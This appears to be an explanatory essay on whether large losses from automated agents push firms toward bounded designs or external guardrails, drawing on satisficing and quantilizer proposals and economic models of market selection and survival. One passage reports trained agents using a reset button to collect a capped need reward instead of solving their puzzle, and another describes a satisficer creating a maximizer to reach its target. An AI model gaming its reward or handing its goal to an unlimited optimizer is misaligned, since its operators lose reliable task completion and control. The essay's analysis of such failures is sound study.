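# Whether costly blowups of aggressive automated agents favor bounded designs

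## What it would mean for losses to favor bounded designs

Companies now leave much of their buying, trading, pricing and driving to automated systems. Some of these systems pursue a goal without a working limit, and occasionally one causes a sudden, very large loss. In August 2012, for example, a faulty order router at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, sent out a flood of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Such an event is a *blowup*, a loss that is large relative to the owner's resources and caused by an automated system acting faster or further than anyone intended.

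Blowups could shift use toward bounded designs, because a design that pushes without limit will eventually ruin some of its owners, and designs with modest aims should then make up a larger share of those that remain. But an owner who survives a blowup can also keep the old design and add external limits. From outside, a system constrained this way looks much like one with modest aims.

### One purchasing agent, set up three ways

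Suppose a warehouse owner uses a software agent to buy stock. If the owner tells it to get as much stock as possible, the agent is an *aggressive optimizer*, because no amount is enough to meet its goal. If the owner tells it to get 500 units and stop, it is a *bounded design*, because the stopping point is part of its goal. The owner could also keep the open-ended instruction but set the company card to refuse any spending beyond $10,000. That limit is a *guardrail*, which restricts the agent from outside without changing its goal. Other guardrails include approval by a manager and a *kill switch*, which stops a system or cancels its outstanding orders at once.

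At $20 a unit, the capped agent and the 500-unit agent each buy 500 units and spend $10,000. If the owner raises the card limit to $20,000, the capped agent continues to 1,000 units, while the 500-unit agent still stops at 500. A fall in the price to $10 would also separate them. An observer therefore learns almost nothing about an agent's aim until the limit or the price changes.

The two setups also fail in different ways. A card limit restricts only spending on the card, so if a supplier offers credit, taking it would still serve the capped agent's instruction. The 500-unit agent depends on a correct count. If deliveries do not register, the target never appears met and the agent keeps ordering, so a bounded aim can lead to a blowup just as an open-ended one can.

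### Proposed bounded designs, and how firmly they bind

A *satisficer* sets a target level, searches, and accepts the first option that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon named this behavior and described it in his Nobel lecture (Simon 1978). A *quantilizer* picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. Other proposals are similar, such as those from SatisfIA, a research project working on AI agents that meet goals stated as constraints and have no objective to maximize.

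How tightly a target binds depends on where it sits. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze a satisficing rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The rule gives option *i* the value

*I*ᵢ = *ρ*ᵢ (*r̄*ᵢ − *S*)

where *ρ*ᵢ is the option's share of all trials so far, *r̄*ᵢ is its average payoff and *S* is the target. The agent takes whichever option has the highest value. Once an option beats the target, its value is positive and rises with its share of the trials, so the agent settles on it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, rarely tried options tend to score best, and the agent never settles. An order for 500 units when the whole market holds 300 is, in practice, an open-ended order. Shinriki and colleagues also note that if *S* lies midway between the expected payoffs of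 the best and second-best options, only the best one passes and satisficing becomes the same thing as maximizing.

People move targets as well. Simon observed that aspirations rise in good times and fall in harsher ones. If an owner raises the order to 600 units after a good quarter and to 700 after the next, the agent is bounded by each order, but the business has no limit on how large the orders can become.

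The wording of the aim also matters, because "make it as certain as possible that there are 500 units", unlike "get 500 units", always leaves the agent something to do, such as recounting the shelves or ordering spares. The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrates this difference with an agent that makes paperclips. With a target of nine, the agent can stop once it is 90 percent sure it has built ten, whereas a maximizer whose utility merely has a ceiling might count its paperclips obsessively. The title states the essay's concern about satisficers themselves, and the research institute MIRI has described one way this could happen, which is that building a maximizer can be a very effective way to satisfice. If the 500-unit agent handed its order to an open-ended agent, the 500 units would arrive, along with many more.

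Quantilizers are partly an answer to that worry. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed them, and the institute's *New paper* (2015) explains the procedure. The designer starts from a distribution of actions, for example purchase plans weighted by how likely a human buyer is to make them. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and draws one at random from, say, the top 10 percent. Human buyers rarely hand the company's purchasing to an unlimited optimizer, so the agent rarely does either. Keeping only the top tenth of the distribution multiplies the probability of any single plan by at most ten, so the expected damage is at most ten times that of drawing from the human plans directly. For the top 1 percent, the factor is a hundred. The guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer limits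 how hard the agent searches for an extreme plan, rather than giving it a target quantity.

A limit on reward does not ensure that a trained system does its job, either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a grid puzzle (fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal) and added a reward for relieving three simulated needs. This added reward could total at most 0.75 per attempt. Some agents also had a button that reset the needs directly. Agents learned the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Yet on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the puzzle earned more than any attempt that left it unsolved. The agents failed because of how they learned, so a designer who inspected only the reward would have missed the problem.

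### The argument that competition leaves only maximizers

Economists were arguing about limited aims long before anyone built software agents. The dispute goes back to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs rather than by the textbook calculation of marginal cost and revenue. Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that some historians regard Armen Alchian's reply as one of the last contributions to that controversy.

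Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that motives hardly matter: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." He asked readers to imagine thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. In the same way, firms that make a profit remain and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as denying that firms can really maximize profits and claiming that markets "adopt" the firms that fit.

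Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, suggesting that firms behave *as if* they maximized expected returns. He compared them to leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight, because leaves grow where the sun is. Firms whose habits happen to match return-maximizing behavior prosper and gain the means to expand, while others lose resources and can last only with "the addition of resources from outside".

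In Alchian's version, the warehouse owner with a 500-unit agent survives as long as the business makes money against its actual rivals. He remarked that the fastest runner wins the race even if everyone loafs. In Friedman's version, that owner loses ground whenever a 501st unit would have sold at a profit. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, supports Friedman's version with a formal model. Each firm draws its output at random on entering the market, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated wealth turns negative. If firms are small relative to the market and entry costs are low, the long-run survivors are, with high probability, firms that produce at or very near their profit-maximizing output and have the best combination of costs and demand. But nothing random happens to a firm after it enters, so the model has no blowups, and losses come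 from competitors crowding in.

Blowups matter because a design can raise its owner's average profit and still make the owner more likely to fail. Suppose the open-ended purchasing agent earns its owner an extra $20,000 a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The owner gains $10,000 a year on average. But an owner who pays out each year's profits and holds $500,000 in reserve would not survive the first such loss, and about 40 percent of such owners would suffer one within fifty years. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) even built a model in which profit-maximizing firms almost surely fail.

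It may not be possible to do this sum in advance. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, conclude from more than sixty years of research that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective when they are not. The probability of an undiscovered software fault seems to be unknown, which gives bounded designs better prospects than Luo's model would suggest. Alchian, however, thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful.

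He also showed how long luck can last, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A trading program with ten profitable years may have been just as lucky, and nobody can judge without knowing how many similar programs started out.

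### Selection, learning and the thing a loss removes

*Market selection* is a change in a population that happens because some members fail and others grow, without any of them changing their behavior. In Alchian's example, only travelers on the road with gasoline can keep going, so moving the gasoline to another road changes the pattern of travel even though no traveler changes course. *Learning* is a survivor's change in behavior after its own loss or someone else's.

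Business failures and redesigns by owners can produce the same share of bounded agents. Suppose 24 warehouses are split evenly between open-ended agents and 500-unit agents. The bounded share rises to two thirds if six of the open-ended owners go bankrupt, or if nobody fails and four of them rewrite their agents' instructions to add the limit. Distinguishing the two requires the histories of individual firms, and asking managers may not help. Alchian imagined an investigator who finds, after a rise in wages, that no businessman has adjusted his workforce. Firms that use less labor for their capital would still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average ratio of labor to capital would fall anyway.

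Alchian also allowed for learning, chiefly through imitation of whatever successful firms have in common. He doubted that firms could find the best course by trial and error in a changing environment, where "trial and error becomes survival or death". A rival can find out fairly easily that a successful firm requires a manager's signature on large orders, but it is much harder to see how the goal of that firm's purchasing agent is worded. Guardrails may well spread faster than bounded aims as a result.

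The effect of a loss also depends on what it removes, the *unit of selection*. A loss may remove a single deployed agent, but if the owner starts another copy with the same instruction, the design is as common as before. It may remove a type of design, as when a vendor withdraws a product and nobody sells another like it. Or it may remove a firm, along with every system the firm ran. A count of bankruptcies is therefore a poor measure of what happens to designs, because one faulty system can bankrupt a company and take down its thirty-nine well-behaved systems too, while a richer company can absorb the same loss and keep using the faulty design.

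Losses also cannot favor a design that no one has tried. In Alchian's account, how common a type becomes depends on its chance of appearing as well as its chance of surviving. Some bounded designs still have little chance of appearing. For example, training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply defending the research group Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI systems in the comments on that proposal. If every available design is aggressive, one that blows up can only be replaced by another aggressive design.

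### The rival predictions

If losses select for bounded designs, aggressive ones should become rarer after blowups, and their replacements should have limited aims. A few years after an open-ended agent loses the warehouse's money, the warehouse, or the competitor that takes over its customers, should be running something like the 500-unit agent. That agent's orders should stay near the target even when credit is cheap again and spending limits rise.

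If surviving firms learn only to add guardrails, they would add caps, approval steps and kill switches while still instructing their agents to get as much stock as possible. These firms could be much safer than before, but only as long as the controls lasted, and their agents would expand whenever a firm relaxed a limit.

Losses might also change little because someone else pays for them. An insurer, customer or lender may bear the cost, or the firm may obtain *refinancing*, new outside money that lets it continue after a loss that would otherwise have ended it. Friedman allowed for outside resources but treated them as an exception. Where they are common, an owner can keep an open-ended agent with few limits on it, and even a very large loss need not remove the firm or the design.

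These outcomes can occur together, since a firm may fail while its competitors keep using its designs. The most common evidence, a company's announcement that it has "introduced limits" after a costly failure, is also the hardest to interpret. The company may have given the system either a new aim or a new guardrail, and the announcement fits both equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing what the system did when the company loosened the limit.

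## The model in which profit-maximizing firms almost surely fail

Friedman expected losses to weed out firms that do not maximize profits. But in Dutta and Radner's mathematical model of that process, every profit-maximizing firm eventually fails, while many other kinds of firm have some chance of lasting forever. The maximizers fail because of how much cash their owners take out. Whether a firm's purchasing agent or trading program has a stopping point is a separate matter, so the result does not directly support bounded designs.

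### Earnings, payouts and failure at zero

Each firm in the model starts with capital *y*. Its earnings are random, with mean *m* and variance *s* per year, and they follow a bell curve, so even a healthy firm has losing years. Earnings in one period have no effect on earnings in the next. The owner withdraws money over time but never puts any back. Capital at time *t* is therefore

*Y*(*t*) = *y* + *X*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)

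where *X*(*t*) is the firm's total earnings so far and *W*(*t*) is the owner's total withdrawals. The firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero.

The simplest policy is to withdraw a constant amount *w* each year, as if the firm were paying interest on a bond that never matures. When *w* is below *m*, the probability that the firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*]

and when *w* equals or exceeds *m*, the probability is zero.

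For example, a warehouse company might start with $10 million and earn $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. In millions of dollars, *m* = 1, *s* = 4 and *y* = 10. If the owner withdraws $500,000 a year, the exponent is −2.5 and the company survives forever with probability 0.92. At $900,000 a year, the exponent is −0.5 and the probability drops to 0.39. At $1 million, the survival probability is zero even though average earnings still cover the withdrawals, because the company's capital fluctuates with no upward trend and eventually reaches zero. A larger starting reserve also helps. With $20 million, the company paying $900,000 a year would survive with probability 0.63.

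### Why the maximizer keeps a small reserve

Alchian had already pointed out that when earnings are random, "maximum profit" has no clear meaning if one choice offers a higher average and another a narrower spread. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of everything the owner withdraws, discounted at the market interest rate *r*. They rejected using earnings instead. Withdrawals bring failure closer without raising earnings, so a firm that maximized earnings would never pay its investors anything.

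With profit defined this way, an owner compares the value of withdrawing a dollar with the value of leaving it in the firm. When capital is low, the dollar is worth more inside the firm because it makes failure less likely and so protects future payouts. As capital grows, failure becomes less likely and each additional dollar adds less protection. At some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call *b*\*, a dollar is worth the same inside the firm as outside it. The profit maximizer withdraws nothing while capital is below this barrier and immediately withdraws everything above it.

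When the firm cannot choose its mean and variance, the proof gives the barrier exactly. If *θ* and −*λ* are the positive and negative solutions of (*s*/2)*x*² + *mx* − *r* = 0, then

exp[(*θ* + *λ*)*b*\*] = (*λ*/*θ*)²

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the warehouse company's barrier is about $8.4 million. A maximizing owner who starts with $10 million withdraws $1.6 million on the first day, and the company never again holds more than $8.4 million.

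That ceiling makes the company certain to fail, and the average time until it does is finite. Whenever its capital is at the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it climbs back. If it does climb back, the company faces the same odds again, much as a player who keeps rolling a die must eventually roll a six. The company that pays out $500,000 a year differs because its reserve tends to grow, so its risk of failure shrinks as the years pass. The yearly risks can then add up to much less than certainty, even over an infinite future.

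Failure can still take a long time. Starting from the barrier, the warehouse company lasts about 121 years on average. At an interest rate of 10 percent, future payouts count for less, so the barrier drops to $5.7 million and the average life shortens to between 27 and 28 years. At 2 percent, the barrier rises to $12.2 million and the company lasts almost 900 years. The theorem applies in all three cases, but an observer would be likely to see many maximizers fail only at the higher interest rates.

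The present value of the payouts shows why an owner might accept that the company is certain to fail. The figures below are for the same company, starting with $10 million, with payouts discounted at 5 percent.

| Payout policy | Probability of never failing | Expected present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 a year | 0.92 | $9.6 million |
| $900,000 a year | 0.39 | $15.2 million |
| $1 million a year | 0 | $15.9 million |
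| Everything above $8.4 million | 0 | $21.6 million |

The maximizing owner gets more than twice as much as the owner who takes $500,000 a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, a dollar due in 121 years is worth less than a quarter of a cent today, so failure that far off costs the owner very little. The maximizer makes no mistake by its own standard, but that standard gives so little weight to the far future that the firm almost surely fails eventually.

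### What the surviving firms might be maximizing

In the fuller version of the model, the firm also chooses its risks, picking a mean and variance from a menu that may change with its capital. Near zero capital, the profit maximizer chooses the highest ratio of mean to variance, as would a firm that cared only about survival. As capital rises, the maximizer accepts more variance in exchange for a higher mean, and at the barrier it takes the highest mean available, whatever the variance.

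Suppose the warehouse company can stock fashionable goods, with mean 1 and variance 4, or basic supplies, with mean 0.6 and variance 1. The ratios of mean to variance are 0.25 and 0.6. A profit maximizer would sell basic supplies when close to failure and fashionable goods when at the barrier. So it is as careful as any other firm when it is in trouble and doesn't gamble, but in good years it paid out money that might have kept it from failing.

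The surviving firms need not have modest aims. Dutta and Radner leave their goals open and stress that such firms can be fully rational and maximize objectives of their own. One possible survivor maximizes its chance of never failing. It withdraws nothing and sets no limit on its reserve, so it is an aggressive optimizer with a different goal. The profit maximizer, by contrast, stops adding to its reserve at *b*\*.

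Other survivors look more like satisficers. An owner who is content with $500,000 a year has a bounded payout, and Majumdar and Radner (1992), in *Survival under Production Uncertainty*, suggested that some owners and managers might be modeled more realistically as trying to meet a minimum standard than as trying to achieve the best. But an owner with a bounded payout can use any kind of software. In this model, the warehouse company might last forever if it ran an open-ended purchasing agent and kept a growing reserve, but it would certainly fail if it ran the 500-unit agent and paid out everything above the barrier. The theorem therefore does not show that giving an agent bounded aims helps a company survive.

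The model also leaves out sudden losses. A firm's capital moves continuously, so it always passes through low levels on its way to zero, and the firm can switch to safer business as it falls. A faulty program that loses hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour leaves no time to switch. A reserve still helps against sudden losses, as it does in the model. A sudden $15 million loss would ruin the warehouse company in its first year under any of these policies. After thirty years of paying out $500,000 a year, the company would hold about $25 million on average and would probably survive the same loss. A company that never held more than $8.4 million could not survive it in any year.

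### How a cautious firm finds investors

A cautious firm also has to attract money, and investors might prefer to fund only maximizers. In the model, investors compare the present value of expected payouts for each dollar they put in. They would reject the company paying $500,000 a year, because they would be paying $10 million for payouts worth $9.6 million. The company paying $900,000 a year offers payouts worth $15.2 million for the same $10 million (leaving aside start-up costs), so some investors might accept it.

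Firms that don't maximize profit can get funded only if the most productive firms cannot use all the money available. If they could, investors could insist on the highest return that any firm could produce, and only maximizers would get funded. When some money goes to weaker firms, the market return falls to what the weakest of them can offer, so the better firms have room to do something other than maximize profit. To get this result, Dutta and Radner require firms to differ enough in productivity that only a negligible share of them are at the very top.

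They show that an entrepreneur could use that room to give the firm a chance of surviving by giving up personal income. Suppose the best firm could return $2 of present value for each dollar invested, while the market return is $1.50. The entrepreneur owes investors three quarters of the payouts and would normally keep the last quarter as income. If the entrepreneur leaves that quarter in the firm, investors still get exactly what they expect, and the firm always has at least as much capital as a maximizing firm with the same luck, so it cannot fail first. If it still has money when the maximizing firm would have failed, it can switch to a constant payout below its average earnings, which gives it some chance of lasting forever.

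Dutta and Radner also consider what happens when new firms keep arriving. If ten maximizers like the warehouse company start every year and last 121 years on average, their number levels off at around 1,200. The number of firms that will never fail keeps growing, so the maximizers' share of the population tends toward zero.

Failure may take a very long time. If a group of companies started with $10 million each, about 67 percent of the maximizers would still be in business after fifty years, compared with 64 percent of those paying out $900,000 a year. The maximizers would do slightly better at first because they stop all payouts when capital is low, while the others keep paying. After two hundred years, the figures would be 19 percent and 47 percent. Automated products change far faster than this, so even if the model described their owners perfectly, ordinary losses of this kind would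 have little visible effect before the products became obsolete.

The most common type of firm also need not hold the most wealth. Dutta and Radner mention an unpublished model of product-market competition by Dutta and R. Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Wealth would matter more than the number of firms to anyone asking which purchasing agents handle most of the world's orders.

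Takeovers might also limit the survivors. A company that pays out half its earnings builds up a large pile of cash, and a buyer could take it over and distribute the money. The main model has no takeovers. Dutta and Radner argue that none will happen if they are expensive enough, and that at intermediate costs the threat of one would reduce hoarding but not necessarily end it. This seems plausible for firms that are hard to buy, but a listed company with decades of surplus cash would be an obvious target.

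### Rescue money and copied firms

In the basic model, a firm that reaches zero cannot get new money at any price. If it can, the maximizer's survival depends on the cost of refinancing. A firm in distress compares the value of restarting, minus the cost of raising money, with the scrap value of its assets. If refinancing is cheap, it raises new money after every collapse and never closes. Knight Capital, for example, stayed in business after its 2012 loss because outside investors put in new money. If the cost rises with each collapse, which Dutta and Radner think is realistic, the owner eventually prefers to sell the assets, and the maximizers disappear as before. The theorem therefore does not apply where investors are willing to rescue the same firm repeatedly on similar terms.

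Copying matters more for software. Dutta and Radner identify only one case where the market selection argument holds, when entrepreneurs can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. No investor would then fund anybody who offered less than the maximum return. Each maximizing firm would still fail eventually, but new ones could replace it, so firms of this type could persist.

For computer programs to fit this case, investors would need to copy the firm's whole set of earning opportunities, not just its software. A vendor can supply the same purchasing agent to thousands of warehouses in a day, but those warehouses still differ in their suppliers, customers, locations and staff, so their potential returns differ too. Copies of a trading program compete for the same trades, and the thousandth may earn nothing. The owner of a profitable program also has good reason to keep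 it secret. The condition comes closest to holding where the software is nearly the whole business, anyone can rent it, and one more user does not reduce what the others earn.

Fast copying can matter even when it falls short of the condition. In the model, any delay in copying leaves some difference between firms, and so some room for entrepreneurs who do not maximize, but a short delay leaves very little. In the earlier example, an entrepreneur who could return $2 in a market that required $1.50 was free to keep a quarter of the payouts in the firm. If copying pushed the market return up to $1.98, the entrepreneur could keep only 1 percent. The firm would still have a positive probability of lasting forever, which is all the theorem requires, but its extra reserve would be tiny.

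Cheap software could also work against the market selection argument. Dutta and Radner assume that a new firm usually has start-up costs it cannot recover. If those costs are zero, they no longer need the limit on copying. A firm without start-up costs earns its highest return per dollar on the first dollar it receives, so at that return it would take almost no outside money. Investors with more money to place must accept a lower return, which again leaves room for firms that do not maximize profits. So a business consisting of a rented program and a bank account might be very easy to copy and still escape the pressure to maximize profits.

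Dutta and Radner also assume that the number of permanent survivors in each new group of firms is independent of the number in every other group. Copied software can break this assumption, because many firms using the same faulty program can all fail in the same week, even cautious ones whose reserves would have covered an ordinary run of bad years.

### Models in which selection favors profit maximizers

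Other economists have built models in which Friedman's prediction does better. Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 Yale dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the models he built for it supported or undermined Friedman's conclusion depending on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) provides one set of assumptions that does support it. As Blume and Easley summarize the argument in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. Suppose two firms start with $1 million each, and one earns 10 percent a year while the other earns 8 percent. If both reinvest everything, the first has 71 percent of their combined capital after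 fifty years and 86 percent after a hundred, even though the second never makes a loss.

Nelson and Winter's account disagrees with Dutta and Radner's mostly because the two define profit differently. Nelson and Winter mean what a firm earns, while Dutta and Radner mean what the owner takes out. A firm that maximizes earnings has every reason to keep money in the business, but one that maximizes the owner's withdrawals stops building up capital at the barrier. Dutta and Radner accept that in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model, the market would have to select profit maximizers. In both accounts, keeping money in the firm helps it survive or grow.

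Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, find the same pattern when owners can consume part of their earnings. Each firm has one owner, who divides revenue between personal consumption and inputs for the next period. The firm cannot borrow or raise outside capital. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital shrinks to zero, so among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, only profit maximizers last.

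However, a less profitable firm can win if its owner is more patient. Survival in this model depends on the return on investment multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Suppose a profit maximizer turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner's discount factor is 0.95, while a less profitable firm turns each dollar into $1.08 and its owner's factor is 0.97. The products are 1.045 and about 1.048, so the less profitable firm takes over the market if these figures persist. As in Dutta and Radner's model, a firm can lose out because its owner takes too much money out too soon.

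The model contains no random shocks, so a firm never has a run of bad luck or needs a reserve, and the mechanism that ruins Dutta and Radner's maximizers cannot operate. In Luo's model, which also supports Friedman, an established firm's output and costs never change, so chance affects it only through the entry of new rivals. These results support Friedman in markets where competitors' prices are the main danger, but they are much weaker evidence about markets where a single faulty program can consume a firm's capital.

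Even without random shocks, selection may fail to settle on the most efficient firms. Blume and Easley give an example with two firms that mostly make different goods, which consumers want in nearly fixed proportions. When the first firm has too much capital, it overproduces its main good, the price collapses and the firm loses money. Capital shifts to the second firm, which then overproduces too. If the two goods are hard enough to substitute for each other, the cycle never dies out.

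A second example adds two firms with inferior technologies. For some consumer preferences, the price swings eventually drive out both efficient firms, leaving only the inferior pair. In a related simulation, a newcomer with an efficient technology and a third of the market's capital also fails. How well a way of doing business performs can therefore depend on how many others use it, so a design that succeeds while it is rare may stop succeeding once it is common.

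Outside investors do not necessarily restore Friedman's prediction. If all investors forecast returns correctly, they never fund inefficient firms, so the market has none to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, whether an inefficient firm survives depends on whether they do. Blume and Easley describe an investor who always puts an eighth of their savings into a technology that produces only 80 percent as much as an available alternative. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. Those forecasts are wrong as long as the first investor has enough money to affect prices. In the example, the second investor gains all the wealth only by starting with about 99.9 percent of it. Otherwise the first investor stays in the market and keeps the inferior technology in business.

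Friedman had treated such funding as an exception. Blume and Easley conclude that the argument is even less successful when it relies on capital markets than when it relies on retained earnings. Investors who are too optimistic about an automated system could keep funding it in the same way, whether it is aggressive or bounded.

Profit maximizers can also lose because of market power. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer shows that a firm large enough to affect its rivals can sometimes outlast them by accepting lower profits, if its behavior hurts them more than itself. For instance, a warehouse chain might buy more stock than it can profitably sell to leave its competitors short. The chain's purchasing would not be bounded, even though it gave up profit.

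A firm that doesn't maximize profit is therefore not necessarily safe or modest. It may be content with enough, but it may also hoard, have patient owners, make lucky mistakes, or harm itself to harm others more. The theorem doesn't show which of these firms a real market would favor. Dutta and Radner's model was simple enough for the economist Ryan Oprea to turn it into a laboratory test.

Blume and Easley guess that in markets with uncertainty, selection will favor the decision rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue. Because the logarithm falls without limit as revenue approaches zero, such a rule avoids any gamble with a real chance of losing everything, even if the average payoff is excellent. A firm that followed it would still not be satisfied at any level of revenue.

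## Population models of risk-taking and extinction

Dutta and Radner's theorem concerns the survival of individual firms, but thousands of owners may run copies of the same design. The design can survive the ruin of many owners if their losses come at different times, but a loss that hits every copy at once may eliminate it. Biologists and economists have studied this difference in models of animal populations in which offspring behave as their parents did. The behavior that leaves the most descendants therefore spreads, much as a purchasing agent spreads when its owners expand or other firms copy them.

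### Shared losses and separate losses

Suppose some animals take an action that always yields 3 offspring, while others take one that yields 2 or 4 with equal probability. Both actions have an average, or *arithmetic mean*, of 3. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, point out that the risky action leads to slower growth if everyone who takes it in a given generation gets the same result. Over one good and one bad generation, the risk-takers multiply by 8 and the cautious animals by 9. The risk-takers' growth per generation is √8, or about 2.83, which is the *geometric mean* of 2 and 4.

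If each animal's luck is separate, about half of a large group of risk-takers gets 2 offspring and half gets 4 in every generation. The group then triples each time, and the risk costs it nothing. For a random multiplier *x*, long-run growth per generation is

exp(E[log *x*]) when everyone shares the same draw, and E[*x*] when the draws are independent.

Many risks have one part that is independent across individuals and another that they share. Brennan and Lo show that the independent part averages out to its mean *μ* within each generation, while the shared part *z* stays random. The population's long-run growth factor per generation is then exp(E[log(*μ* + *z*)]).

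If all members of a type face the same random outcome, and one possible outcome is zero offspring, the type's geometric mean growth is zero, however good the other outcomes are. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) simulates animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny generations, which occur 75 percent of the time, valley nests produce three offspring and plateau nests produce none. In rainy generations the results reverse. Always choosing the valley gives the highest average number of offspring, and a type that did so grew from 10 animals to about 15.9 million in 13 generations. It then outnumbered a type that chose the valley 75 percent of the time by more than 500 to one. Rain in the next generation left it with no offspring, while the mixed type reached 174 million by generation 25. The risky type was unlikely to last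 even that long, since the probability of thirteen sunny generations in a row is only about 2 percent.

The mixed type survives by spreading its risk, not by being a bounded design. A company does the same when it runs purchasing agents from several vendors. If each animal's risk were independent, spreading it would give no advantage, and always choosing the valley would be best. Brennan and Lo calculate that if 50 animals each have an independent 45 percent chance of leaving no offspring, the chance that all of them fail is about five in a billion billion. Robson and Orr (2021) argue similarly that selection favors greater human aversion to risks that affect everyone than to risks that affect individuals.

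The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956, applies the geometric mean to betting by having a gambler stake the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Zhang, Brennan and Lo note in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (2014) that this policy is best for investors only if they have logarithmic utility, a particular attitude to risk.

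### Three designs compared

The same arithmetic applies to warehouse owners who reinvest everything they earn. In the example below, an aggressive design usually increases its owner's resources by 50 percent but loses 95 percent of them in one round out of ten. A bounded design earns 10 percent every round. A third design adds a guardrail to the aggressive one, which limits the loss in a bad round to 50 percent.

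| Design | Good round (90%) | Bad round (10%) | Growth per round if all copies share losses | Growth per round if losses are independent and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | × 1.5 | × 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.355 |
| Bounded | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Aggressive with guardrail | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.40 |

The aggressive design does better than the bounded one if losses are independent and pooled, but worse if every copy fails in the same round. The guarded design does better than both in either case. After twenty rounds, two of them bad, $1 million grows to $3.7 million under the aggressive design, $6.7 million under the bounded one and about $370 million under the guarded one.

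These numbers are only an illustration, and the first comparison is close. If the bounded design earned 5 percent a round instead of 10, the aggressive design would beat it even with shared losses. The example also assumes that the bounded design has no bad rounds, although a faulty stock count could cause one. The guarded design leads the bounded one by much more. Even if the guardrail slowed the business enough to cut the gain in good rounds from 50 percent to about 20 percent, the guarded design would still match the bounded one.

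Independence does not help an owner who bears every loss alone. Such an owner's resources still grow by a factor of about 1.07 per round in the long run, because the effects of good and bad rounds multiply. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) explains why the owners' combined wealth can grow faster for a while. With enough independent owners, it grows at the arithmetic rate for a limited period, mostly because of a few owners who have had no bad rounds. Over a long enough period, the combined wealth of any fixed number of owners falls back to the geometric rate.

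Pooling is what gives each owner the higher rate. The owners might belong to one parent company that redistributes capital after every round, or they might insure one another. If just two owners of the aggressive design split their resources equally after each round, their long-run growth rises from 1.07 to about 1.29, well above the bounded design's 1.10. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive a general version for resources that grow at an average rate *a* with random fluctuations of size *σ*. A single owner's long-run growth rate is *a* − *σ*²/2. For *N* owners who share equally and have independent luck, it is *a* − *σ*²/(2*N*). If each pair's fluctuations have correlation *ρ*, the rate cannot rise above

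*a* − *ρσ*²/2

however many owners join. With perfect correlation, sharing achieves nothing.

Pooling can work even when owners share some losses. Suppose each owner still has a bad round one time in ten, but some of these rounds come from a common fault that strikes every copy of the aggressive design at once, and the rest come from faults that strike owners individually. If a large group of owners pools its resources, the aggressive design stays ahead of the bounded one until the common fault causes about 88 percent of an owner's bad rounds. This figure assumes that the common fault leaves owners with 5 percent of their resources. If it left them nothing, even a very rare common fault would eventually eliminate the design.

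### When the guardrail fails

Guardrails can fail too. If the guardrail fails in a fraction *q* of bad rounds and all copies share the loss, the logarithm of the guarded design's growth is

0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1[(1 − *q*) log 0.5 + *q* log 0.05] ≈ 0.296 − 0.230*q*

The bounded design's figure is log 1.1, or about 0.095, so the guarded design stays ahead unless its guardrail fails in more than about 87 percent of bad rounds. Even a spending cap that worked in only one bad round in five would keep the guarded design ahead.

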